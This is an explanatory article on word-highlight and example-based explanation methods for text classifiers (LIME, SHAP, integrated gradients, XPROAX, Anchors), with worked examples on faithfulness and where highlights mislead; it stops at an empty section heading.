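# Word highlights and example-based explanations for text classifiers: what each reveals and where each misleads

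## What can a reader be shown about a text classifier's decision?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort social-media comments into hateful and neutral, or restaurant reviews into positive and negative. Modern classifiers learn the task from labelled examples, which produces a large collection of numerical weights that nobody can read as a list of reasons. Researchers have therefore built separate tools that show people something about a trained classifier's individual decisions. Some highlight the words that mattered to the decision. Others show similar texts next to the original, with the classifier's label for each.

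Some of the demand for explanations comes from people affected by a classifier's decisions. Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2020), in *Explaining Sentiment Classification with Synthetic Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars*, give the example of someone whose comment was removed by a social network because a classifier labelled it hate speech, and who wants to know why. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, cite Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act as an existing legal right to an explanation. Developers also want explanations, mostly to find faults.

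### What the classifier returns

Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, gave a small neural network a one-line restaurant review from Yelp, "the desserts were very bland." The network labelled it negative with a confidence of 0.99. It had been trained on 20,000 Yelp reviews of at most 16 words each, and it labelled 95.48% of 4,000 unseen ones correctly. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2024) describes the network's eight layers. Three dense layers turn words into numbers, then an LSTM (long short-term memory) layer processes the words in order and carries information forward from the earlier ones, and then four more dense layers follow, the last of which gives the output.

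Such a network outputs a probability for each label. Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021), in *XPROAX*, write the output as a pair, ⟨p₊, p₋⟩, and the label is the class with the higher probability. For the dessert review the pair is roughly ⟨0.01, 0.99⟩. The 0.99 is the network's own estimate and does not guarantee that the label is right (about 180 of the 4,000 test reviews got the wrong one). The probability is still useful because it can change when the label does not. If deleting a word lowered the negative probability from 0.99 to 0.70, the label would stay the same, and an explainer that used only labels would miss the word's effect.

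An explainer that treats a classifier as a black box uses only its inputs and outputs. It sends in a text, gets probabilities back, and repeats. When it replaces "bland" with "good" in the dessert review, the network returns positive with a probability of 0.91. Sometimes this is the only option, because the company that owns the classifier exposes only an interface. In other cases the weights are public, but inspecting them does not help. The explainer needs no knowledge of the architecture, so the same tool works on a neural network and on a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote). Such tools are usually called "model-agnostic". They assume that the explainer can query the classifier without limit, a generous assumption that Lampridis and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both state openly.

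### One decision, after the fact

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, describes explaining a prediction as showing, in words or pictures, how the parts of an input relate to the model's output. Such an explanation is local because it concerns one decision, while a global explanation concerns the classifier as a whole.

In the notation of Günther and colleagues, a local explanation algorithm takes a decision function f and one input x₀ and returns an explanation E(f, x₀). The explanation may change when x₀ changes, even though f stays the same. When Cai and colleagues fed the Yelp network single words, "horrible", "terrible" and "bland" were among the ten adjectives with the most confident negative outputs. This is a small global fact about the network, but only "bland" bears directly on the dessert review, since the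 other two words do not occur in it. Conversely, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a word may matter a great deal to one decision and hardly at all to the classifier's behaviour in general. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey by Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), also includes an intermediate kind, explanations of a single label, such as what the classifier associates with "negative" across all texts.

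Post hoc ("after the fact") methods explain a classifier after it has been trained. They do not change the classifier, so accuracy does not suffer. The alternative is to build a model whose own workings a person can follow, which Madsen and colleagues call intrinsic interpretability. They note a common criticism of post hoc methods, that there is little reason to expect a model to be explainable when nobody designed it to be. They respond that intrinsic designs tend to be specific to one task and industry rarely builds them, whereas a post hoc method can be applied to whatever classifier is already in use.

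### Five forms for one review

The entries below show each form of explanation for the sentence "the desserts were very bland." All but the last are taken directly from XPROAX output printed in Cai et al. (2023). XPROAX is an explainer that produces several forms at once.

| Form | Specimen | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Word highlights | "bland" in red, as the main contributor to the negative label | Which words here mattered to the output? |
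| Factual example | "the ingredients were very bland." (negative) | What else gets this label? |
| Counterfactual example | "the desserts were very good." (positive) | What would change the label? |
| Extrinsic word | "good" | Which absent words would matter? |
| Frequency summary | "bland" in 3 of 5 factual examples, "good" in 4 of 5 counterfactual ones | Which words recur in similar texts? |

Word highlights, also called a saliency map, show the text with a colour behind each word. Each colour represents an attribution score, a number meant to measure how much the word contributed to the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the explanation as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), with one real number for each of the n words or word-pieces in the input. In the figures of Cai and colleagues, red marks a contribution to the negative label and blue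 a contribution to the positive one, and a stronger colour means a larger score. There are many ways to compute the scores. For example, one can delete words and observe how the output changes, compute how steeply the output changes as a word's numerical representation changes, or average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words, as SHAP does. Scores from different methods may not mean the same thing, even though the highlighted text looks the same.

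A factual example is a text close to the explained one that the classifier gives the same label. A counterfactual example is also close, but the classifier gives it a different label. (Lampridis and colleagues call the two "exemplars" and "counter-exemplars".) Both definitions use the classifier's label, even if a reader would disagree with it. One of the five factual examples that XPROAX lists for the dessert review is "the sausage were very good.", which reads as praise but is on the list because the network labels it negative. The grammatical error comes from the text generator that wrote all the examples on the list.

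By comparing examples, a reader can form a view about how "bland" affects the label without seeing any scores. In "the ingredients were very bland." and "the sides were very bland.", the noun has changed but the label has not. In "the desserts were very good.", the noun is the original one, but the adjective has changed and the label has flipped. The examples don't show which training texts influenced the prediction, which Madsen and colleagues list as a separate question. A generated sentence about bland ingredients may not have been in the training data at all.

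The remaining two forms are by-products of how these explainers work. To explain one decision, an explainer queries the classifier on altered or similar texts, called the neighbourhood of the original. If those texts are new sentences, they contain words that the original lacks. Cai and colleagues call these words extrinsic and the original's own words intrinsic, and XPROAX scores both kinds in the same calculation. How many extrinsic words a reader sees depends partly on a decision about presentation. For the dessert review, the 2023 output has three, "good", "sausage" and "rooms", while the 2024 paper lists only "good" for the same sentence because it keeps only words with distinctly high scores.

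A frequency summary, such as those produced by the method XSPELLS, lists the most common words in the factual examples and, separately, in the counterfactual ones, with each word's relative frequency. Lampridis and colleagues used XSPELLS to explain a random forest's negative label for a tweet that calls a film debut "eminently forgettable". The summary includes "trash", "imperfect" and "unfunny" on the factual side, at 0.05 each, and "fun" (0.10) and "remarkable" (0.07) on the counterfactual side, none of which appear in the tweet.

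The summary in the table is a hand count over XPROAX's ten examples, because the published summary for the dessert review looks like a misprint. The published one consists of "within", "num" and "days", which appear in none of the XSPELLS examples beside it. Cai and colleagues had already published the same three words with the same frequencies in 2021 for a different text, an Amazon review title about French students.

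### Where the forms come from

LIME (2016) produces the word highlights in most later comparisons. It deletes words from the text at random, queries the classifier on what is left, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients become the words' scores. Because it only deletes words, its explanations can't include words from outside the original text. People still use LIME. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of its variants, rank it among the most prominent model-agnostic methods, and *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) names it alongside SHAP as a standard post-hoc method.

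Lampridis and colleagues built XSPELLS in 2020 partly because those deletions can leave meaningless fragments for the classifier to label. XSPELLS instead generates whole new sentences with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a text into a short list of numbers and can turn such lists back into text. It outputs factual examples, counterfactual examples and the frequency summary, but no highlights. The team tested it on two collections of tweets, one labelled for hate speech and the other containing opinions about films.

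XPROAX followed in 2021. Cai and colleagues again used an autoencoder, but they chose a different one, searched its space differently, and brought back the word highlights. XPROAX shows the reader the coloured sentence, the extrinsic words, five factual examples and five counterfactual ones. The 2023 paper extends this work and calls the method XPROA; the 2024 paper returns to the name XPROAX.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

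Anyone who reads English could have coloured "bland" red without querying the network, so the fact that the highlight looks right is no evidence about the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction.

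They invented a system to show how much the two can differ. It highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The system would help its users make better decisions, since they would trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its outputs, so good results for users do not establish faithfulness either. Whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals is a third quality, which Sun treats separately as utility.

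An explanation can look absurd and still describe the classifier accurately. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one decision highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", fragments of message headers that have no connection with either subject. The explanation is believable as an account of the classifier because "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. A reader who dismissed it as silly would miss that the classifier had learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task.

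Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who knew the model well enough to assess faithfulness would not need the explanation. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not match what the model did. They also want faithfulness verified in models that are supposedly interpretable by design.

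Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge a weakness in their definition of faithfulness. Nobody has settled what the "reasoning process" of a neural network is, or how to compare two such processes. Instead, researchers mostly test what a faithful explanation would imply, for example by erasing the highlighted words and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to pass every such test. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so there will always be some input where it doesn't match the model. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness for a particular model and task, or even for a particular region of inputs. A method could then be good enough for short film reviews but not for question answering.

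## What does a LIME word score measure?

A LIME word score is a coefficient in the linear formula that LIME fits to the classifier's outputs on randomly altered copies of the text. The score depends on the classifier, but also on how LIME alters the text and how well a linear formula can fit those outputs.

### From a text to a list of scores

LIME first turns the text into a list of ones and zeros, with one entry for each distinct word. A 1 means the word is present and a 0 means LIME has deleted it. The restaurant review "the desserts were very bland" has five distinct words, so the full text is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and "desserts were bland" is (0, 1, 1, 0, 1). The classifier may work with something much less readable, such as numerical word representations. Ribeiro and colleagues keep the list of ones and zeros separate from the classifier's input so that the explanation refers to things a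 person can recognise.

LIME makes copies of the text and deletes words from each at random. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) gives the exact sampling rule for the released program's default settings. For a text with d distinct words, LIME draws a number s from 1 to d, each equally likely, picks s of the words at random, and removes every occurrence of them. It repeats this 5,000 times by default. The average copy loses (d + 1)/2 of its distinct words, slightly more than half, so a typical copy is badly broken English.

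LIME runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability of the label being explained. With more than two labels, it explains each label's probability separately. Running the copies takes little time for a small classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues report that explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 copies, took under three seconds on a laptop.

Copies that resemble the original count for more. LIME measures the cosine distance D between a copy's list and the list of all ones, which for s deletions comes to 1 − √(1 − s/d), and gives the copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²). The constant σ sets how fast the weight falls. Mardaoui and Garreau write 2ν² in place of σ² and call ν the bandwidth; its default is 0.25. For the dessert review, the default gives these weights:

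| Words deleted | Example of what is left | Distinct texts of this kind | Weight of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "the desserts were very" | 5 | 0.91 |
| 2 | "desserts were bland" | 10 | 0.67 |
| 3 | "desserts bland" | 10 | 0.34 |
| 4 | "bland" | 5 | 0.09 |
| 5 | (nothing) | 1 | 0.0003 |

Each row supplies about a fifth of the 5,000 copies, so roughly 1,000 are empty texts that hardly count. The explanation is based on just 31 distinct texts. Cai and colleagues list this as a weakness of random deletion, because a short text does not have enough different fragments to learn from.

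LIME then looks for the linear formula that best reproduces the recorded outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues write the task as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

with these symbols:

- x is the text to explain, and ξ(x) is its explanation.
- z is a damaged copy of x, and z′ is its list of ones and zeros. The sum runs over all the copies.
- f(z) is the classifier's probability for the chosen label.
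- g is a candidate formula, g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + w_d z′_d, and G is the set of all such formulas. The coefficient wⱼ is the score of word j. (Ribeiro and colleagues leave out the constant w₀, which Mardaoui and Garreau include.)
- πₓ(z) is the distance weight of the copy, as in the table.
- L is the weighted sum of squared errors, and Ω(g) is a penalty on complicated formulas.

For text, the penalty is zero if the formula uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more, so a reader never sees more than K scores. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits the formula on those words by ordinary least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 in their simulations. A word without colour may have narrowly missed being selected, so it may still have had an effect.

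### A worked example with two words

Suppose a sentiment classifier is given the text "not good". Deleting words can produce only four texts, counting the original. Assume the third column shows the classifier's probability of "positive" for each text, all four texts carry equal weight, and the fit has no penalty term.

| Text | List (not, good) | Classifier | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.275 |
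| "good" | (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| "not" | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.225 |
| (empty) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.675 |

When all four combinations are weighted equally, a word's coefficient is the average effect of adding it with and without the other word present. Adding "not" to "good" changes the output by −0.8, and adding it to the empty text changes it by −0.1, so "not" scores −0.45. Adding "good" to the empty text changes the output by +0.4, and adding it to "not" changes it by −0.3, so "good" scores +0.05. The average output is 0.475, so the constant is 0.675.

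A highlighted version of the text would show "good" in a faint positive colour, but deleting "good" from the original text raises the probability of "positive" from 0.1 to 0.4. The word therefore lowers that probability by 0.3 there, even though its LIME score is positive.

The arithmetic is correct, but the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is present, and a formula with one number per word can only give the average of +0.4 and −0.3. The formula therefore gives 0.275 for the full text, where the classifier gives 0.1, and it misses the other three outputs by the same 0.175. It accounts for about 63% of the variation in the four outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits the copies and showing the user that figure, which a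 highlighted sentence alone does not include.

The scores also depend on which texts LIME samples. The rule that Mardaoui and Garreau describe always removes at least one word, so for "not good" it would produce "good", "not" and the empty text, but never the original. A formula with three coefficients can match the outputs for these three texts exactly, however the texts are weighted. It would give "not" −0.1 and "good" +0.4, and predict 0.8 for the full text, where the classifier gives 0.1. Adding the original with equal weight returns the scores to −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good", although the classifier hasn't changed. Two words are an extreme case, and one text more or less matters little among the roughly one billion possible fragments of a thirty-word review.

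### What LIME returns for classifiers that people can read

Running LIME on a classifier whose decision rule is already known can show what a score means. Mardaoui and Garreau did this with algebra, in what they describe as the first theoretical analysis of LIME for text.

They proved that as the number of copies grows, the scores approach fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the text and LIME's settings. The guarantee is very loose. The number of copies it requires grows with the ninth power of d and with exp(10/ν²), which is more than 10⁶⁹ at the default bandwidth. In their experiments on Yelp reviews of about thirty distinct words, 5,000 copies were enough to bring the scores close to the predicted values.

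If one classifier's output is the sum of two others' outputs, its limiting LIME scores are the sums of theirs. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its LIME scores are the averages of the trees' scores, apart from sampling noise. Anyone who knows what LIME returns for simple rules can therefore work out what it returns for a sum or average of those rules.

For a wide bandwidth, where all copies count about equally, Mardaoui and Garreau also found a compact reading of the score. Up to a constant factor and small errors, the score of word j is

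average output over copies that keep word j − average, over the other words, of the same quantity

A word scores high if the classifier's output tends to be higher on copies of the text that keep that word than on copies that keep a typical other word.

The simplest rule outputs 1 if a particular word is present and 0 otherwise. LIME gives that word a score of 1 and every other word 0, as it should. If the rule requires p words to all be present, LIME gives them the same positive score and the rest of the text scores close to zero. In the wide-bandwidth case, the theoretical gap between the scores of a word in the rule and a word outside it is 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)), which is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for a pair and 0.3 for three.

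LIME finds the right words, but a word's score can differ from the effect of deleting it from the original text. For example, if a rule outputs 1 only when a text contains both "not" and "bad", deleting either word from such a text drops the output to 0, the largest change possible. Yet each word scores only about 0.5, because the other word is already missing from about half of LIME's altered copies, and in those copies the deletion changes nothing.

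LIME can also give a word a positive score when deleting that word alone wouldn't change the output. In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) ran LIME on a classifier that outputs 1 if a review contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". Their review contained all three words. LIME gave "good" the highest score and gave "not" and "bad" equal, smaller positive scores. The theory predicts about 0.7 for "good" and 0.2 for each of the others. But deleting any one word leaves the output at 1, because either "good" or the pair "not" and "bad" remains. All three words have positive scores because LIME deletes several words at a time, which can remove "good" along with "not" or "bad" and change the output to 0.

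Many older text classifiers are linear, and they usually work on TF-IDF values. A word's TF-IDF value grows with the number of times it occurs in the text and shrinks with the number of documents in the collection that contain it; the program then rescales the values so that the text's list of them has length 1. For such a classifier, Mardaoui and Garreau derive

score of word j ≈ 1.36 × λⱼ × φⱼ

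where λⱼ is the classifier's own coefficient for the word and φⱼ is the word's TF-IDF value in the text. The product λⱼφⱼ is exactly what the word adds to the output, so here the score has a clean meaning. The factor 1.36 comes from the rescaling. When LIME deletes other words, the values of the remaining ones go up, and each of them appears slightly more influential than it is in the intact text. The factor is about the same for every word, so the ranking survives. Mardaoui and Garreau derived the result for an unlimited bandwidth but found that it also matched runs at the default.

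Lopardo and Garreau compared the words that LIME ranked highest with the words that truly contributed most, using logistic classifiers on three collections of reviews. The overlap (shared words divided by all the words on either list) averaged between 0.94 and 0.96. They ran the same test on Anchors, a method that returns the shortest set of words that keeps the label the same at least 95% of the time when other words are removed. Its overlap was between 0.22 and 0.67. Anchors is designed to find a sufficient set of words rather than every contributor, so this result is only weak evidence against it. On the rule with "good" or "not" and "bad", it returned only "good". Users who expect both tools to highlight the same words will be confused, and Lopardo and Garreau wrote their paper largely to warn of this.

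The theory is weakest on bandwidth. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it, and they find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, with the same classifier and text. Their analysis also leaves out the step that selects K words, and its exact results cover only linear classifiers and rules about which words are present. For a neural network, the scores still stabilize as LIME samples more copies of the text, but no formula relates them to the network's internals.

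### Shapley values and integrated gradients

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned them into the explanation method SHAP. The Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here F is the set of all words in the text, the sum runs over every set S of words that does not include i, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the output when only the words in S are known. The formula gives the average change in the output when word i is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the text's words one at a time.

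The words in "not good" can be added in two orders. If missing words are deleted, "good" changes the output by +0.4 when it comes first and by −0.3 when it comes second, which again averages to +0.05, and "not" again gets −0.45. Only the starting point differs. Shapley values start from the output for the empty text, 0.5, and adding the two word scores gives exactly the classifier's output, 0.5 − 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.1. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They prove that only Shapley values satisfy it together with two other conditions: an absent word scores zero, and a word's score cannot fall when the classifier changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every context.

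They also show that a LIME-style regression returns Shapley values if it uses particular weights. A copy that keeps k of the text's M words needs the weight (M − 1) / (C · k · (M − k)), where C is the number of ways to choose k words from M. For the dessert review, this gives 0.20 to a copy with one word deleted, 0.07 with two or three deleted, and 0.20 again with four deleted. A copy containing only "bland" therefore counts as much as a copy missing one word, whereas LIME's distance weights favour the nearly complete copy by about ten to one. The full and empty texts get infinite weight, which forces the formula to match the classifier's output on both. LIME's own weights are a rule of thumb and don't force this match, so its scores need not add up to the classifier's output. Scores that do add up can still have the sign problem, since "good" scores +0.05 under both methods.

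SHAP, as formally defined, sets f(S) to the model's expected output given only the words in S, rather than its output after the other words are deleted. This expectation is hard to compute, so practical versions approximate it, usually by assuming that words are independent of one another, which is a strong assumption for language.

Integrated gradients work from inside the network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of input i as

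IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, x is the numerical form of the text, x′ is a neutral baseline (all zeros is the suggested choice for text), and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the text, measures at each point how steeply the output responds to input i, and accumulates the result. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Each word enters the network as many numbers, so a word's score is the sum of the scores for its numbers. The method needs the network's gradients, so it can't be used on a black box, but 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough.

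Sundararajan and colleagues give a small example on which integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree. The output is the smaller of two inputs, so it rises from 0 to 1 when the inputs go from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients credit the whole rise to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line between those points. Shapley values credit half to each input, because raising either input alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who argue for integrated gradients, concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

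### Scores for large language models

Researchers now apply the same method to large language models (LLMs), with little change if the model acts as a classifier. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) explained the decisions of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews. They replaced random words with a mask symbol and read the logit of the positive class, which is the raw number that the network converts into a probability. Scores in logits are therefore not percentage points. In the simplest conversion, adding half a logit raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but a probability of 0.99 only to 0.994.

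Free text is harder to handle because a regression needs a number to fit. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) uses the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns the output into a number. It tries several, including the log probability of the original answer and automatic ratings of how closely a new answer matches it. Butler and colleagues use perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its original answer after part of the prompt is hidden. The number can also measure success at a task, as in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026), which applies LIME-style regression to whole components of a prompt.

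What LIME counts as an effect depends on which number is used to represent the model's output. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) adapts LIME to delete whole sentences from a prompt, and does so in two versions. The first keeps the model's answer fixed and measures how far the log-likelihood of a chosen sentence in it drops. The second has the model write a new answer to each shortened prompt and measures how much of the chosen sentence's content is lost. With a fixed answer, if the model would now state the same fact in different words, the old wording becomes less likely and the deleted sentence receives a higher score for a change of phrasing. New answers avoid this problem but add noise, because a small change to the prompt can lead the model to generate very different text, as *RoPE-LIME*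 (Picov and Goru, 2026) points out.

A LIME explanation that once took three seconds on a laptop can now require paying an AI company for calls to its model. Rezaee and colleagues allow LIME at most 1,000 queries per prompt. Their prompts average about 15 sentences, which can be kept or removed in more than 32,000 combinations, so LIME always reaches the limit and each explanation takes 1,000 calls.

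Both teams reduce the number of queries to the original model by moving the work to a smaller one. Picov and Goru query the closed model once to get its answer, then use an open model, Qwen-8B, to estimate how likely that answer is under each altered prompt. Rezaee and colleagues use 20,000 queries to train a separate network of 181 million parameters, which can then score prompts without further queries. This saves queries overall after 20 prompts.

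The saving changes what the score measures. In Picov and Goru's set-up, it measures how Qwen-8B responds to deletions, while the answer came from GPT-4o mini. They tested their method on 50 quiz questions, in each of which they had marked the five most influential words by hand. It agreed with the marks better than a method that queried GPT-4o mini for every damaged prompt (an F1 score, which combines hits and false alarms, of 0.51 against 0.37). But agreement with human marks tests plausibility and can't show that GPT-4o mini relied on the marked words. Rezaee and colleagues did test their scores on the model they were explaining, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it to write a biography once from only the selected sentences and once from only the remaining ones, and compared how well each result supported the target sentence. The difference was 0.108 for their network and 0.131 for LIME with newly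 written answers, so the network's saving came with some loss of accuracy.

More queries do not fix the scores for "not good". Butler and colleagues found that linear word scores stopped improving as they added more masked copies, because the scores leave out interactions, effects that belong to a combination of words. Their method, ProxySPEX, fits decision trees to the masked outputs and extracts the important combinations along with the single words. For "not good", adding one term for the pair reproduces all four outputs exactly, with a constant of 0.5, −0.1 for "not", +0.4 for "good" and −0.7 for the two together. An earlier method, *SPEX* (2025), also looks for combinations, and in one example it picked out three sentences that people had marked as jointly necessary to answer a question. SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for 100 words or sentences, and ProxySPEX needs roughly a tenth of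 that. Scores for combinations are also harder to read, since a highlight has no obvious way to show a number that belongs to two words at once.

### What a score allows a reader to claim

One query to the classifier shows what happens when "good" is deleted from "not good", so a reader with only that question does not need LIME. Deleting each word in turn takes one query per word, 5 for the dessert review compared with LIME's 5,000, and shows each word's effect when the rest of the text is intact. Single deletions miss cases where one word makes up for the loss of another, as in the review with "good", "not" and "bad", where deleting any one word leaves the output unchanged. LIME detects these cases because it deletes several words at once, but its scores then also reflect the words' effects in altered texts that the reader never sees.

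A LIME score also doesn't show which other texts it applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made this criticism of their own method in *Nothing Else Matters*, a few months after publishing it. They argued that even if a linear explanation is accurate for texts close to the original, a user cannot easily tell how close a text must be, or whether the explanation applies to the next review. They proposed if-then rules, the idea behind Anchors, partly because a rule's conditions specify when it applies. LIME also calculates the score for "bland" only from versions of the text that keep or remove the word, so the score is not evidence about replacing "bland" with "good".

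A score supports a claim about average sensitivity to deletion, around one text and under one sampling scheme. The score for "bland" estimates how much keeping the word changes the estimated probability of "negative", on average, across copies of the review with random words deleted. Copies with fewer deletions count more, and the other listed words are held fixed. The claim is incomplete without the number of copies, the bandwidth, the quantity recorded and the quality of the fit. Changing any of the first three can change the score, and a poor fit means that the average hides large differences between contexts.

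## When does a highlighted word give the wrong idea of the model?

### Fragments and short texts

LIME scores the words of "the desserts were very bland" by querying the Yelp network on fragments such as "desserts very" and "were bland". The network was trained on complete reviews, so its training did not determine how it should label fragments. Cai and colleagues object that random deletion treats words as independent, although grammar and meaning connect them. They add that the fragments can make an explanation less representative of the text the classifier handles in use. A score may then accurately summarise behaviour that no real review would trigger. A dishonest owner could also exploit the difference between fragments and real texts by building a classifier that appears harmless on the former but behaves differently on the latter.

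The way a program removes a word can change the explanation a good deal. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran LIME on BERT, a pretrained language model that many text classifiers of the time were built on. They had trained BERT on texts containing artificial marker words that determined the label, so they knew which words LIME should rank first. They removed words by erasing them, replacing them with BERT's mask symbol, or replacing them with its symbol for unknown words. In one test on short film reviews with two markers each, markers filled 88% of LIME's top two places with the unknown-word symbol and 62% with the mask symbol. Erasing did worse on average than replacing. The researchers suspect that the unknown-word symbol worked better because it appeared in the reviews during BERT's training, whereas the mask symbol did not.

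Some fragments do get sensible outputs. Cai and colleagues list ten nouns, including "dessert" and "soup", for which the Yelp network returns a probability near 0.5 when the noun is the whole input. It confidently classifies "bland" alone as negative. But the researchers chose these words for a later test, so the list is weak evidence about fragments in general.

Short texts also give LIME few distinct fragments. "I love this story" has only 15, counting the empty one, and LIME has to fit five coefficients from them. Querying each fragment once and weighting the results correctly would give coefficients with no sampling error, so more copies of the same fragments would not help.

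For long texts, the number of copies LIME uses matters. In one test by Bastings and colleagues, BERT's label depended on the order of two markers. With 100 copies, the markers filled 71% of LIME's top places for sentences of about 20 words, but only 44% for reviews about ten times as long. For the long reviews, the figure rose to 70% with 1,000 copies and 71% with 3,000.

### The low score for "bland"

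LIME highlights "bland" more strongly than any other word in the dessert review, but still only in a pale colour. Cai and colleagues call this a poor match for a decision made with 0.99 confidence. They compare it with "i love this story", where "love" got a higher score although the classifier was less confident. They suspect that LIME's scores are inconsistent from one prediction to the next.

The comparison is weak because the two explanations come from different classifiers, whose scores are not on a common scale. A random forest trained on Amazon review titles labelled the story, and a neural network trained on Yelp reviews labelled the desserts.

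A low score can also be correct when confidence is high. The score estimates how far the negative probability falls when "bland" is deleted, and that probability can't fall far if the network already gives the rest of the sentence a high one. Suppose the full review gets a negative probability of 0.99. If "the desserts were very" gets 0.90, deleting "bland" lowers the probability by only 0.09, and a pale highlight is correct. If the fragment gets 0.50, the deletion lowers it by 0.49, and something else must explain the pale highlight.

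Cai and colleagues do not print the output for that fragment, but one of their examples suggests that the remaining words lean negative. Their generator-based explainer lists "the desserts were very clean." as a factual example, which means the network labels it negative, although "clean" is not a complaint. This evidence is indirect, since the network may have learned something odd about "clean". Even the output for that fragment would not determine the LIME score, because LIME also averages over fragments that lack other words. Still, LIME does not always give this network's adjectives low scores. They averaged 0.44 in template sentences that Cai and colleagues wrote for a stability test.

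Replacing "bland" with "good" lowers the negative probability from 0.99 to 0.09. So "bland" may matter little compared with no word at all and still decide the label compared with "good". Even if LIME measured the effect of removing "bland" perfectly, a reader who took the pale colour to mean that the network hardly relied on the word would be wrong about the effect of replacing it with "good". One extra query, on the review without "bland", would show how much of the negative label the other words account for.

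### Two methods, one text

Lopardo and Garreau found that LIME and Anchors often highlight different words, even for simple classifiers. They also found that repeating a word can remove it from the explanation. In their example, the classifier returns "positive" only if a text contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very very very very good!", Anchors usually highlights both words. With a fifth "very", it usually highlights only "good", although the classifier still requires both.

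This happens because Anchors masks each occurrence of a word separately, with probability one half, so all four copies of "very" disappear together in 1 of 16 altered texts. The label therefore stays the same in 93.75% of the altered texts that keep "good", just short of the 95% that Anchors requires. With five copies the figure is 96.9%, and "good" meets the threshold on its own. A reader who doesn't know about the sampling could easily conclude from the missing "very" that the classifier ignores the word. LIME removes all occurrences of a word at once, so repetition doesn't affect its scores for this rule.

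Attribution methods also give conflicting results. Bastings and colleagues applied four of them to one film-review sentence containing the name "eastwood", with BERT as the classifier. One method scores each word by the size of its gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes as the word's numerical representation changes. It ranked "eastwood" highest. LIME and a method that multiplies the gradient by the word's representation both ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients ranked it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier had tied certain names to a label could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

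Part of this conflict may come from how the methods treat direction. The size of a gradient is never negative, while the other three methods can give a word a negative score. A word that pushes strongly against the label could therefore rank first by gradient size and last by another method, and both rankings would be correct by their own definitions. Readers can't tell which kind of score a colour scale shows unless its definition is stated.

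### What the impossibility theorems rule out

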